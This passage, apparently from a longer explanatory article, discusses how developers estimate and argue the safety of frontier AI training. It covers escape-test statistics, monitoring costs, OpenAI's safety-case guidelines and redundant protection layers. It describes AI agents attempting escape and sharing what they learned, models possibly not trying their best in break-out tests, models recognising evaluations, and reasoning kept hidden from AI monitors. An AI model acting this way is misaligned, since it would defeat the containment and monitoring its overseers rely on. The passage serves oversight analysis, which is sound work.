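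If 300 such attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 1% per attempt. But with 1,200 agents, a 1% chance each would mean about 12 escapes. Even at one in 10,000, there would be an 11% chance that at least one escaped. Both figures treat the attempts as independent, but the agents in July shared what they learned. The test also works only if the models do their best to escape when asked.

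Worst-case planning takes computing power and delays development. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, according to Help Net Security, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The approach also becomes harder to sustain once people start using a model for real work. OpenAI's employees give its models access to the company's code and internal messages, and a model too limited to do any harm with that access would also be of little use. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment.

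An analyst can also report a limit instead of a best estimate. In the invented example with automatic stops during outages, the upper limit was one escape in ten years. A regulator willing to accept one in five years could approve the system without knowing what it would choose to do, while one who wanted no more than one in 100 years would have to ask for better safeguards. A limit is useful only if it can settle the decision. METR's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is of little use for deciding whether the model is dangerous, and the upper figure was too high for METR's tasks to measure.

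### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

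A safety case can include a PRA, but it does not need a probability for every branch. For example, a developer might argue that a model in training cannot reach the internet even if it tries, on the evidence that attempts to break out have failed, that monitoring catches what the sandbox misses, and that staff can stop the model in time. This argument does not require an estimate of how likely the model is to try. The developer does have to state the argument's assumptions, such as that the models did their best in the break-out tests, so that critics can challenge them.

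In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult when each new level of ability brings new complexity.

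According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, strengthen containment, monitor training as it happens, track how often models recognize tests, and set limits beyond which training may not continue. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, any one of them should be able to veto the training run, and the managers in charge of training should be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews.

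The limit on test recognition may be the hardest to apply. Hobbhahn worries that any method of reducing evaluation awareness might only make it less visible. In one small experiment, Apollo and OpenAI removed every training example that mentioned a test, and evaluation awareness still rose. If developers adjust a model until it stays under the limit, they may end up with one that no longer mentions tests but still recognizes them. The measurement would then be inaccurate because developers had acted on it, just as a published ranking of terrorist targets can become inaccurate once terrorists respond to it. OpenAI tries to prevent part of this through guidelines that keep the chain of thought hidden from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training is less likely to teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

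Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy". OpenAI says it now uses four layers of protection, so that others can prevent harm if one fails. But its monitoring consists largely of AI models that read the reasoning and actions of other AI models. A model that learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning could weaken several layers at once. A safety case that counted those layers as independent would repeat the mistake of putting both pumps in one room. The 35-second stop control adds more protection because it fails for different reasons.

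The September guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the long-running model that failed while OpenAI's staff were using it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review at every stage from research to public release, and said its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the results. These reviewers all belong to OpenAI or its foundation, whereas the group that reviewed the NRC's reactor study included some of the study's critics.
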